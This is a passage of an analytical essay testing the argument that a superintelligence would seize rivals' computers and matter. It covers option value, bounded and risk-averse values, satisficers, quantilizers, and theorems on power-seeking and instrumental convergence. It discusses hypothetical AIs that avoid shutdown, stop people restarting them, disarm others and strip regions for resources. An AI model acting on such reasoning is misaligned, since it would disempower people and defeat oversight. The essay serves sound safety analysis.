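Forste's preference for reusing existing hardware mostly affects when the system rebuilds it, as with the diamond-maker. Suppose a computer produces one unit of results per day, and rebuilding it takes 100 days but makes it 1,000 times as productive. The rebuilt computer would make up for the lost output in less than three hours. Reuse is better if the system needs results within those 100 days, or if it needs the old computer to design and build the new one. The second situation seems most likely early on, when the system depends heavily on machines that people built.

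### The argument from lost information

Bishop argued that a conqueror loses irreplaceable information held in the patterns of atoms that made up its opponent. He considered the burning of the Library of Alexandria the greatest crime in history. In his view, matter, space and free energy are the most plentiful and least valuable resources, and the important thing is how atoms are arranged and how those arrangements develop together. Bishop wrote that a superintelligence would at least be clever enough "to know that it cannot know the consequences of its information destruction".

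Bostrom called the objection "completely unconvincing" without saying why. Finney granted that a takeover could permanently destroy useful information, but thought the loss might be trivial compared with what a few hours of nanotech computing would generate.

A day later Finney gave a more specific argument. He recalled a proposal by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler to create AI by simulating the evolution of life. If this worked, one could run the simulation until it produced a civilisation, with its own artists, revolutions and Library of Alexandria, and repeat this as often as one liked. Finney argued that the destruction of the United States would then matter no more than the structure lost when a bird pulls a worm out of a lawn, though he wasn't sure the numbers worked.

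Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 that simulating, in one year, the neurons in a billion years of evolution would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. If each operation erases a thousand bits at Landauer's limit and room temperature, the low estimate implies a power use of about 30 terawatts, somewhat more than humanity uses today. The high estimate implies about three quarters of the Sun's output. Neither estimate includes simulating the animals' environment. Finney's plan therefore looks possible for a civilisation that has harnessed a star, but not with the "few more cubic meters of nanotech computers" he suggested for each extra history.

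Even if the plan worked, it would replace the amount of information but not the particular facts. A simulated civilisation's library wouldn't contain the lost plays of Sophocles. In a passage that Finney quoted, Forste argued that information about his own past might be valuable to him in ways he didn't yet know, and that once it was lost, nobody could reconstruct it with reasonable effort. Even if somebody did, finding it in a "haystack of cosmic computational goo" would take a great deal of effort. A short book contains about a million bits, so a machine that printed random texts of that length would need around 2^1,000,000 attempts to reproduce a particular book, and nobody would recognise it when it appeared.

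Finney replied that he couldn't imagine a plausible situation in which such a powerful entity would need facts about its biological past, though he allowed that his imagination might be failing him. His challenge is fair, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Bishop and Forste were talking about uses that nobody can foresee.

Finney himself suggested one possible use. In a message about the ethics of first strikes, he wrote that a power which lived with competitors and dealt with them creatively would arguably be better prepared for surprises. Bishop replied that this was the point of his information objection. Bostrom thought a dominant power could design in as much diversity as it wanted afterwards, and needn't risk its existence or "give up half of the universe" to get it.

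Bostrom is probably right that a superintelligence could manufacture variety, but it is less clear whether it could manufacture independence. Suppose three advisers each make a mistake 10% of the time and the system follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes because they had the same designer, it is wrong 10% of the time. A former rival's mind would be useful because the superintelligence didn't design it. That is a reason to keep the mind, or at least a working copy, but probably not a reason to leave it half the universe.

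### Option value

Sandberg put the case for preservation more simply. Academics pile up papers in their offices in case they need them, and other intelligent beings might keep a biosphere for the same reason. He wrote that it will survive if K < R + C, where K is the cost of keeping it, R the cost of removing it and C the cost of recreating it.

In the formula, K must include what the system gives up by not using the matter for something else, and C should be multiplied by the probability that the system will want the biosphere back. If the biosphere can't be recreated, C should be the loss from doing without it, because an infinite C would require the system to keep anything it couldn't recreate, even a pebble.

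Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the economics behind this in 1974, in a paper about whether to develop natural areas. Development is irreversible, but someone who preserves an area can still develop it later. If the owner will learn more about the area's value, preserving it has an extra benefit, because the owner can use that knowledge to decide whether to develop. Economists call this benefit option value, or more precisely quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so someone who cares only about the average result should still sometimes wait, even when developing at once looks better than never developing.

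Suppose a system would gain 10 units of value by converting a rival's computer, but there is a 5% chance that the computer contains something worth 1,000 units to the system, which conversion would destroy. The system can find out for certain by inspecting the computer, at a loss of 1 unit.

- Converting at once is worth 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.
- Never converting is worth 0.
- Inspecting first, and converting only if nothing valuable turns up, is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

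The best choice depends on the chance of finding something:

| Chance of something worth 1,000 | Convert at once | Never convert | Inspect first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.5 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 5% | −40 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | −940 | 0 | −0.5 |

Inspection is best whenever the chance is between about 0.1% and 90%, but this caution doesn't save many computers. At a 5% chance, the system converts 95 of every 100 that it inspects. Most owners would just lose their hardware later, and a few would keep theirs because it turned out to be valuable to somebody else.

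The result depends on a reliable inspection. If the system overlooks a fraction m of the valuable cases, inspecting first is worth 8.5 − 49.5m. This is negative when m exceeds about 17%, and the system should then leave the computers alone. Bishop's claim that a superintelligence can't know the consequences of destroying information implies that m is high, because no inspection today can reveal what will be useful in a million years. If he is right, the case for sparing computers is much stronger than it is with a perfect inspection. But the system may also think that valuable cases are much rarer than 5%, and below about 0.1% it would take the matter without inspecting.

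### Whether a copy is enough

A system can get the information in a computer without keeping the computer. Suppose copying everything valuable reduces the total value by 1, as inspection does. Copying and then converting is worth 10 − 1 = 9. This is more than inspection is worth, because the system also gets to use the matter in the 5% of cases where it finds something, so caution no longer prevents any seizures.

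If the copy loses a fraction f of whatever was valuable, the expected value of copying falls to 9 − 50f. Copying is better than inspecting only if f is below 1%, and it is worse than leaving the computer alone if f is above 18%.

How much matter a copy takes up depends on how much detail it records. If the connections between neurons are enough to describe a human brain, the description might take around 10¹⁶ bits. DNA can store about 10²¹ bits per gram, so the copy would weigh about ten micrograms, less than a hundred-millionth of the brain's weight. But a brain has about 10²⁶ atoms. Recording each atom's type and position takes several bits, so a memory that stored one bit per atom would have to be larger than the brain. A small copy therefore leaves out almost all of the atomic detail, and the system has to decide what to leave out before it knows what it will need.

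It couldn't count on recovering the rest later. Physicists generally think the laws of nature never destroy information completely. *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*, a post on Scott Aaronson's blog, explains that the writing on a burned sheet of paper is formally still present in the smoke and ash, and that a civilisation in the extremely remote future might conceivably reconstruct it. In practice, this doesn't help anyone read a burned letter. A commenter on the post recalled a talk in which Charles Bennett concluded that some information must escape to where we could never catch up with it.

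A stored copy also does nothing until somebody runs it. Bishop cared about how arrangements develop together as well as the arrangements themselves, and a scan preserves a city only as it was on the day of the scan. The system could run the copy, and *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by Bostrom, notes that an extra copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing apart from hardware. The system wanted that hardware for other purposes, but efficient hardware could run the copy on a small part of the matter that the original occupied. For a system that values only information and what it can learn from it, copying therefore answers most of Bishop's objection, as long as the scan misses little, but it does not protect the owners of the original computers.

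## Which values call for all available matter

A system that can copy whatever is useful in a rival's computer needs a separate reason to want the matter. Premise 2 provides one by assuming that more matter in the preferred arrangement is always better. In 1997 Bostrom relied on the stronger assumption that twice as many valuable structures are twice as good. When Feynman asked what a conqueror would get that the asteroid belt couldn't provide, Bostrom answered that half the universe was at stake, "the chance to double the amount of value-structures you can create". His assumption holds only if each structure adds as much value as the one before, which isn't true for many values.

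### How value grows with matter

Let V(m) be the value of having m tonnes of matter in the preferred arrangement. Suppose a system has m = 1 million tonnes and could try to take g more from a rival, with probability p of failing and losing everything. The attempt is worth making when (1 − p) × V(m + g) > V(m). The table gives the highest p at which this holds for five simple value functions.

| Values | V(m) | Highest risk worth taking for one more tonne | Highest risk worth taking to double the million |
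|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | m | 1 in 1 million | 50% |
| Square root | √m | 1 in 2 million | 29% |
| Logarithmic | ln(1 + m) | 1 in 14 million | 4.8% |
| Levelling off | 1 − e^(−m/100,000) | 1 in 2.2 billion | 1 in 22,000 |
| Capped | m up to 100,000, then flat | None | None |

The system with capped values is like EvMick's satisfied society. It gains nothing from the last tonne of matter, even if acquiring it uses no resources. All the other systems would take another tonne on those terms, however much they already had.

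Diminishing returns do not stop a system from seizing matter when the attempt is certain to use up less matter than it gains. Every system except the capped one would use up 0.9 tonnes to gain one tonne, because it would end up with more. The shape of the curve matters only when the attempt is risky, or when matter competes with something else the system values. Under square-root values, for example, a system with a million tonnes gains only 0.0005 units of value from one more tonne. It would leave a rival's one-tonne computer alone if it valued the computer's present work at more than that.

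An upper limit on value doesn't always make values satiable. A system that values the fraction of reachable matter that is diamond can never score above 1, but each tonne of diamond adds as much value as the last, so the system takes the same risks as the linear system.

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AI systems to have values that level off early, so that w dollars' worth of resources has a value of 1 − e^(−0.01w). They imagine an AI that has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. It cooperates if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5, where x is the payment in dollars, so $394 is enough. At the same odds, an AI with linear values would refuse anything less than 98% of the universe. Thornley and MacAskill argue that the first AI would have no reason to abandon its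 values, even though preferring $394 looks foolish, because those values satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility.

As they acknowledge, this stops working once the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. No payment can then be large enough, because even an enormous one is worth less than 1. Values that level off therefore offer little protection against the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind if it is nearly certain to win.

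### Limits of time and place

Discounting makes distant matter less attractive. Suppose V adds up the tonnes in use each year, and each year counts 5% less than the one before. A star like the Sun has a mass of about 2 × 10²⁷ tonnes. Launching a one-tonne probe at nearly the speed of light to capture such a star is then worthwhile only if the star is within about 1,200 light-years.

But this discounting doesn't stop expansion. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pointed out that it reduces the present weight of the resources used to launch a probe in the far future by the same factor as the present value of what the probe will bring. An outpost at the edge of the 1,200 light-years can send its own probe to the next star, only a few light-years further on. With a much steeper discount, such as each hour counting half as much as the one before, even the nearest star would be too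 far away to be worth reaching, though a neighbour's computer might still be worth taking.

V might instead depend only on what happens in one place, such as the system's home planet. Bostrom argued that such a system would still have instrumental reasons to harvest the rest of the cosmos. It could build computers to work out better uses of the planet, and build stronger defences around it. The benefit of extra matter would fall steeply, but so would the effort of collecting it, because the system would need to launch only one self-copying probe successfully. This argument seems right for unoccupied space. A distant rival's computer is a worse target, since its owner may resist and the same materials are available elsewhere. The most likely reason to take it is that the rival might one day attack.

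Some values favour taking less. If V is minus the number of tonnes of matter the system itself has disturbed, taking another tonne always lowers V. But if V counts disturbance by anybody, the system has a reason to disarm everyone else. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to be off as early as possible would normally switch itself off, but if it expected people to keep restarting it, it would have a reason to stop them.

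### A million paperclips

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system with capped values may still have a use for more matter after it appears to have reached its cap. He imagined an AI with orders to make exactly one million paperclips. Suppose it makes them, counts them and is 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded. It could still have miscounted, or its memory of making them could be false. If V is 1 for success and 0 for failure, stopping now has an expected value of 0.999999, and any check that might reveal a mistake in time to correct it has a slightly higher expected value. So the AI keeps checking and acquires more hardware to do so.

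Bostrom had made the same argument in *The Superintelligent Will* about an agent that wants 32 paperclips, provided that the extra resources have no relevant downside for the agent. The argument also depends on the assumptions that no level of confidence is high enough for the AI to stop and that the task has no end.

Even a tiny penalty for each recount changes the result. Suppose each recount finds nine tenths of the remaining mistakes but subtracts a billionth of the value of success. The first recount adds 9 × 10⁻⁷, the second 9 × 10⁻⁸ and the third 9 × 10⁻⁹. A fourth would add less than it subtracts, so the AI stops after three.

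This AI's values don't include galaxies, so it doesn't mind using one up, but it does care about risk to the paperclips. No amount of checking can add more than 10⁻⁶, so if V requires the paperclips to survive, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fight that destroys them is enough to make seizing other computers a bad idea. If V requires only that the AI has made a million paperclips at some point, a fight can't undo a success, so the AI has much less to lose, but it still has very little to gain. A million paperclips weigh about a tonne, and 94 recounts of the same quality would reduce the chance of a mistake to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The argument for using whole galaxies depends on gains so small that almost any disadvantage outweighs them.

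One of Bostrom's doubts, that the AI's own memory or reasoning may be faulty, is harder to remove by recounting. The AI can't rule out such faults by using the same memory and reasoning again, so it might want several independently built computers to check its work. That would take more hardware than a recount, but it isn't clear why the AI would need hardware that belongs to others.

A deadline also limits how much matter the AI would take. If the order is for a million paperclips by midnight, nothing the AI does after midnight can change V, unless it is unsure of the time. Before midnight it would still use whatever it could get, but it couldn't get much in a few hours. An order for delivery "as soon as possible" sets no such limit, because the AI could deliver the paperclips and then start checking that it had. An order for a million paperclips every year has no end either, but it gives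 the AI a reason to avoid provoking resistance, which could stop it from making the next year's paperclips.

Diminishing marginal utility wouldn't be enough by itself to prevent this kind of endless checking, though a reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that AIs need it for that purpose. The paperclip AI already gets no value from additional paperclips, but it keeps checking because a small chance of failure remains.

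### Satisficers

The most obvious fix is to let the AI stop when it is sure enough. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, whereas a maximiser looks for the best one. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. It meets that target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because the expected number is then nine.

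Armstrong argued that such an agent is probably as dangerous as a maximiser. If U is what the agent values and E stands for expectation, then in general

E(U, if there is an agent maximising U) ≥ E(U, if there is an agent satisficing U).

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser.) So if a satisficer has a plan that would reach its target, it could also get there by rewriting itself as a maximiser. For a system that can easily modify itself, this may be simpler than carrying out a complicated plan.

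The argument shows only that a satisficer has no reason *not* to become a maximiser, which is weaker than the title's claim. Several commenters objected that a satisficer which already expects to reach its target has no reason to change. One of them, BruceyB, gave a case where a satisficer does have a reason. Sally the satisficer has a target of nine paperclips and enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and ten if she turns those down. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the ten, which raises the average to nine, so she can reach her target only by rewriting herself. Another commenter replied that an agent which chooses a whole strategy in advance, and sticks to it, could plan to refuse the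 nine without rewriting anything.

Another objection concerns whether the target applies to the expected number of paperclips or the actual number. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected result of ten, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. If paperclips beyond the ninth have no value, the same gamble is almost worthless, and a paperclip maximiser would be a terrible replacement for the agent. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded value function. He is right, and this brings back the problem of endless checking.

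Even a satisficer that never changes itself could build a maximiser to do the work, and the maximiser might carry on after the satisficer's goal was met. But a satisficer might prefer modest requests to a takeover, which would provoke opposition. Seizing every computer on Earth and buying a box of paperclips could both be good enough, and Armstrong's definition doesn't specify how the agent chooses between such plans.

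### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule for making that choice. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by γ. A 0.01-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 1%. *Explained simply* mentions that drawing a number of actions from γ and taking the best is easier and almost as good.

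A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to take any given action as someone who follows γ, so the harm it is expected to cause is at most 1/q times as great. Suppose γ describes the plans a human engineer might propose for making paperclips, and one in a billion of them involves seizing other people's computers. Even if those plans rank highest, a 0.01-quantilizer seizes computers with a probability of at most one in ten million. It is also unlikely to hand its work to a maximiser, as long as doing so is very rare under γ.

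This doesn't make premise 2 false, because a quantilizer's value function can be linear. The quantilizer leaves most matter alone because of how it chooses actions. The 1997 argument therefore holds only if the system maximises its values, and a system can have values that rank physical states without maximising them.

The protection depends on γ. If one plan in a thousand under γ involves seizure, the same quantilizer could seize computers 10% of the time. Nobody has a record of what people would do with a superintelligence's abilities, so that fraction is hard to estimate. Lowering q makes the system more effective but weakens the guarantee, and at q = 10⁻⁹ the limit in the paperclip example no longer excludes anything. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten choices in a row, each can make an unusual step up to ten times as likely,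 so an unusual sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under γ.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, found that quantilizing has better guaranteed performance than other strategies if the demonstrations behind γ are good enough and the stated objective overestimates performance. If the objective underestimates performance, either imitating the demonstrations or optimising outright does better. There is also no established way to build a quantilizer, and one proponent of risk-averse AIs, in a reply on Forethought's newsletter, called training one an open problem.

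A later proposal, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, describes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, so overshooting is a failure too. Such an agent has no use for matter that would take it past the target. But there may be many ways to hit the target, and some could involve other people's computers, so the agent also needs a good rule for choosing among them.

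### Values that make any behaviour optimal

In 1997 Bostrom took the superintelligence's values as given. If that means they could be anything, his claim is too strong, because any behaviour is optimal if V is 1 for the history in which the system behaves in exactly that way and 0 for every other history. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this observation in 2018 to argue that maximising expected utility doesn't imply pursuing goals in the ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches.

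A superintelligence could sit still forever and leave every other computer alone. Its values would be fixed and would rank histories, as premise 1 requires, but more matter would not help satisfy them.

One could try to exclude such cases by allowing V to rank only states of the world at a single moment. Ngo (2019) considers this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, using the example of a traveller who goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each leg. The traveller has wasted $150 if they care only about where they are and how much money they have, but if they care about histories, they may like going round in circles.

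But the restriction also excludes sensible goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and the state of the world at any one moment may not show whether that has happened. Ngo added that restricting V to states doesn't exclude every trivial case, since any behaviour is optimal for an agent that values all states equally. He later doubted that his two definitions, one for states and one for histories, were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

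Nobody is likely to build a superintelligence whose only value is one exact sequence of twitches. Designers want results, and training that rewards results doesn't favour one pattern of twitches over another that works equally well. The title of the AI Impacts essay similarly claims that there is a "force" towards goal-directed behaviour, even though logic doesn't require it. This is a good reason to expect values that concern outcomes, but it depends on how people build and train such systems.

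Bostrom's claim therefore has to be about typical or likely values, and "typical" needs a definition. If we assign a random value to each complete history, doing nothing may be as likely to lead to the highest-valued history as seizing a galaxy. If we assign random values to outcomes instead, a system that controls more matter can usually bring about more of those outcomes.

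## Theorems on agents that strip regions for resources

Control over matter is useful even to a system that doesn't care how the matter is arranged. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot built only to play chess will, unless it is designed very carefully, resist shutdown, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. His later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), adds that such a system has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them. Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental values would raise the chance of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided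 Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and we wouldn't normally say that people who file tax returns to avoid trouble have a drive to file them.

### A universe of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned this informal argument into a small mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The model's universe has n regions, each in one of finitely many states. A single agent chooses an action for every region at every time step. A region's next state depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there.

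The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it can divide some of the pool among the regions, and the resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each region then returns resources, which may be more or less than the agent sent. Resources in this model can include technology, which makes new actions available, and whatever the agent needs to travel to regions it couldn't affect before.

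The agent's value function is a sum over regions:

V(s) = V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + … + Vₙ(sₙ)

V depends only on the final state. The agent picks the strategy with the highest V among those that its resources and the rules of the universe allow.

The theorems use three definitions:

- The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Vᵢ is the same for every state of that region.
- A *null action* brings in no resources beyond those the agent sent.
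- A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that never loses the resources the agent puts in and at some point brings in new ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind projects that pay for themselves, such as solar panels.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i and has a strategy that takes only null actions there, and the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the strategy leaves idle. The lemma is that the agent can add the cheap lunch and do exactly as well. Its resource pool is never smaller than it would have been, so it can still do everything it planned elsewhere, and what happens in region i doesn't affect V. If the old strategy was optimal, the new one is too. The result is weak because leaving the region alone may be equally good.

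The main theorem gives a condition under which the agent does worse by leaving region i alone. Let u be the most value the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i. If a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a plan in the other regions that is worth more than u, then every optimal strategy takes resources from region i. A strategy that takes none is worth at most u plus the fixed value of region i, and the agent could beat that by combining the cheap lunch with the better plan.

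This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region. Let Δ be the difference in value between the best and worst states of region i. If the plan elsewhere beats u by more than Δ, every optimal strategy still takes resources. Suppose resources from a rival's data centre would let a system raise the value of everything else from 100 to 130. If the state of the data centre can make a difference of at most 20, the system takes something. If it could make a difference of 40, the theorem doesn't apply, but the system might still take something because it may not lose the full 40 by doing so.

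Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the proofs are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorem is weaker than the claim that the agent strips the region. It requires only that the agent take one action that brings in something new, such as collecting sunlight from the data centre's roof or buying an hour of computing time. A working computer can be a resource in the model, so the agent might take the rival's hardware and keep it running.

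### The Bit Universe

In the paper's main example, the agent takes nearly everything. Each region has m cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X. It can also use one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. A region's value is its number of 1s multiplied by a weight.

Suppose region h has weight zero, while the other regions have positive weights and together contain at least m 0s. Then every optimal strategy burns all the cells in h, or all but one.

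A strategy that leaves two cells in h unburned can't be optimal. If there is still a 0 in another region, the agent could burn one of the two cells and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 is left, the agent must have burned at least one cell outside h, because the m − 2 cells it burned in h can't provide enough energy to flip m 0s. It would have done better to spare that outside cell, burn one of the two remaining cells in h instead, and use the other to make sure the outside cell was a 1.

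With m = 10, suppose h contains ten cells and the only other region contains ten 0s. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn five of the 0s to flip the other five, so it ends up with five 1s. If it burns h, it can flip all ten 0s and end up with ten 1s. The pattern in h is irrelevant because a 0 and a 1 provide the same energy. Similarly, Bostrom's superintelligence doesn't care whether another computer has already organised the matter.

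An agent can destroy what people have stored in a region even if it values that region. When h has a positive weight, an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in h, because the agent could burn one of any two 0s to flip the other to a 1. Suppose h is the only region and the people who live there have stored a short text as five 1s and five 0s. The agent burns two of the 0s and flips two more. The region now has seven 1s instead of five, which is better by the agent's values, but the text has been destroyed.

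The agent may even sacrifice a region that it values more than one it leaves alone. Suppose regions a, b and c have weights of 1, 3 and 2 and one cell each. The cell in a is a 1 and the other two are 0s. The best strategy is to burn the cell in c and use the energy to set the cell in b to 1. The agent leaves a alone, despite its lower weight, because the cell in a is already in the state the agent prefers.

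This depends on the agent valuing only the number of 1s. If it valued the exact text in h more than anything it could do with the energy, it would preserve the text. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that an agent is unlikely to protect what people value unless somebody designs it to, because human preferences are complicated and the agent pushes the universe to a state that is extreme by a standard unrelated to them.

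### What the model assumes

The agent has no opponents in this model. A region can contain people or rival systems, but only as part of its dynamics. Because the model is deterministic and the agent knows all its rules, the agent already knows how those people or systems will respond to every action. The agent is outside the universe, so nothing can attack it unless someone adds a special rule that allows this.

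The model also assumes that the agent's values are additive across regions, so it doesn't cover an agent that wants two regions to match or wants variety across regions. In the model, regions affect one another only through the pool of resources.

One can partly represent resistance by supposing that every attempt to seize a well-defended region uses up more resources than it brings in. The region then offers no cheap lunch, and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem assumes that a cheap lunch exists, and so assumes much of premises 5 and 6 of the 1997 argument, which are that taking gains more than it loses and that the system is able to take. It also assumes that extra resources would improve the outcome elsewhere, which is false for a system whose values can be fully satisfied and already are. The theorem shows that a system with purely instrumental reasons would take resources if these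 conditions hold, but it is not evidence that they hold.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who claimed that powerful agents would leave people alone because resources are so abundant. In the model, even if other regions are richer, the agent takes resources from ours as well, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. They doubt that taking the Earth's resources would use more than it yields, given that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and has about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in its biomass. The answer to Feynman's question about the asteroid belt is the same.

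The agent in the model can act in every region at once. The answer is less convincing for a system that can't, because it might leave an awkward rival alone until much later. By the same reasoning as before, the agent would trade with a region's inhabitants only if trade brought in more than force would.

### Counting reward functions

The region model starts with an agent whose values are known. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) asks how an agent tends to behave when its values are unknown. The paper's agents move between finitely many states and collect a reward in each. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

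Here, "most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least half of the shuffled versions, ignoring ties, favour the action with more options.

For example, suppose an agent cares only about the long run and can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is "off". There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. "Off" gets the highest reward in six of them, so in the other 18 the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

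The proof pairs reward functions. Suppose one branch of the environment contains a copy of another, meaning the same structure of options with different states, possibly with extra options. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller branch, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours the larger branch. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the larger branch as the smaller one. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive lets the player reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

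Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as the average value it can achieve from that state across many reward functions, corrected for the reward it is already getting. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent cares about the long run, its power is 1/2 in the "off" state and 2/3 in a state from which it can settle in either of two places. With n such places, its power is n/(n + 1), so each extra place soon adds very little. Going from 100 places to 101 adds less than 0.0001, which would give an agent little reason to take risks for the extra place.

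Seeking more power isn't always optimal. In one small environment, moving to a state with a power of 3/4 is the best choice for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. For the rest, moving to a state with a power of 2/3 is best, because going through the higher-power state would be a detour.

These theorems don't show that an agent would seize other computers. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents which care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. They expect agents in a room with a vase to tend not to break it immediately, since that would remove options. Dismantling a rival's computer may also remove options if nobody can rebuild it. Keeping the computer intact and controlling it would usually preserve more options, so the theorems at best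 support taking control.

### Biases in random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also studied agents whose desires are random. He found that such agents, if rational, are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more options later. He did not find a general bias towards acquiring resources.

A bias towards an action doesn't guarantee that an agent will take it. Suppose an agent can have A now or wait and choose between B and C. If every ranking of the three is equally likely, two thirds of agents will wait and a third will take A. Someone who knows only that an agent's desires are random can therefore reasonably bet that it will wait.

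Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws on two further points from Gallow. First, an agent biased towards preserving its options need not be biased towards maximising the chance that they remain. It might avoid a choice that leads to certain shutdown, for example, without wanting to conquer the world to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of shutdown further. Second, disempowering people could itself remove options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

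The same may be true of destroying rival computers, although a superintelligence that could build new minds would lose fewer options by doing so. According to Thorstad, Gallow concludes that showing that agents will seek power in a problematic way requires more assumptions about what they are like and what they want.

### How much power an agent would pursue

Thorstad's main objection is that the arguments for instrumental convergence establish much less than arguments about catastrophic risk need. He distinguishes three claims:

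- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's definition uses the word "implying" to move from the claim about usefulness to the claim about pursuit. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and may not sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Even agents that pursue power may want only a little, just as most people want to get paid but very few want to rule the world.

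Bostrom's 1997 claim is at least as demanding as the claim about catastrophe, since brains count among the other computers.

Thorstad then considers whether flaws in training could produce agents with such extreme priorities. He accepts that AI systems will probably have somewhat wrong goals, but an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea isn't a threat to humanity. To be a threat, an AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care so much about something else that it would disempower them anyway. Thorstad doubts that systems that understand human morality will have goals this wrong. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can know the right answer without acting on it, and GPT-4o is far less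 capable than a superintelligence.

He makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. One is that they concern the wrong step in the argument. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why people couldn't stop an AI that already wants something that would disempower humanity, but not why it would want that. Power in their sense is also useful for goals such as saving whales.

Another objection is that designers could easily change the result. Suppose they replace "off" with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it only counts sheep. In the example with four states, the agent could settle in three places besides "off". If Dreamland has 1,000 places to settle, it contains the highest reward in 1,000 out of 1,003 cases on average, so most reward functions favour going there. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, this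 solves the designers' problem. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that all the dreams are much the same, but then counting states was also a poor way to predict that agents avoid shutdown.

This objection seems strong. The number of options depends on how finely someone divides the world into states, and an agent may not care about most of the differences. A diamond can have a huge number of isotope patterns, but to a diamond-maker they amount to one option. More matter allows more arrangements, but these give an agent more useful options only if its values distinguish between them.

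The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a reward function that favours robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime but hardly makes him more likely to commit one. How likely a trained AI is to have a given set of values depends on its training.

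Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking.

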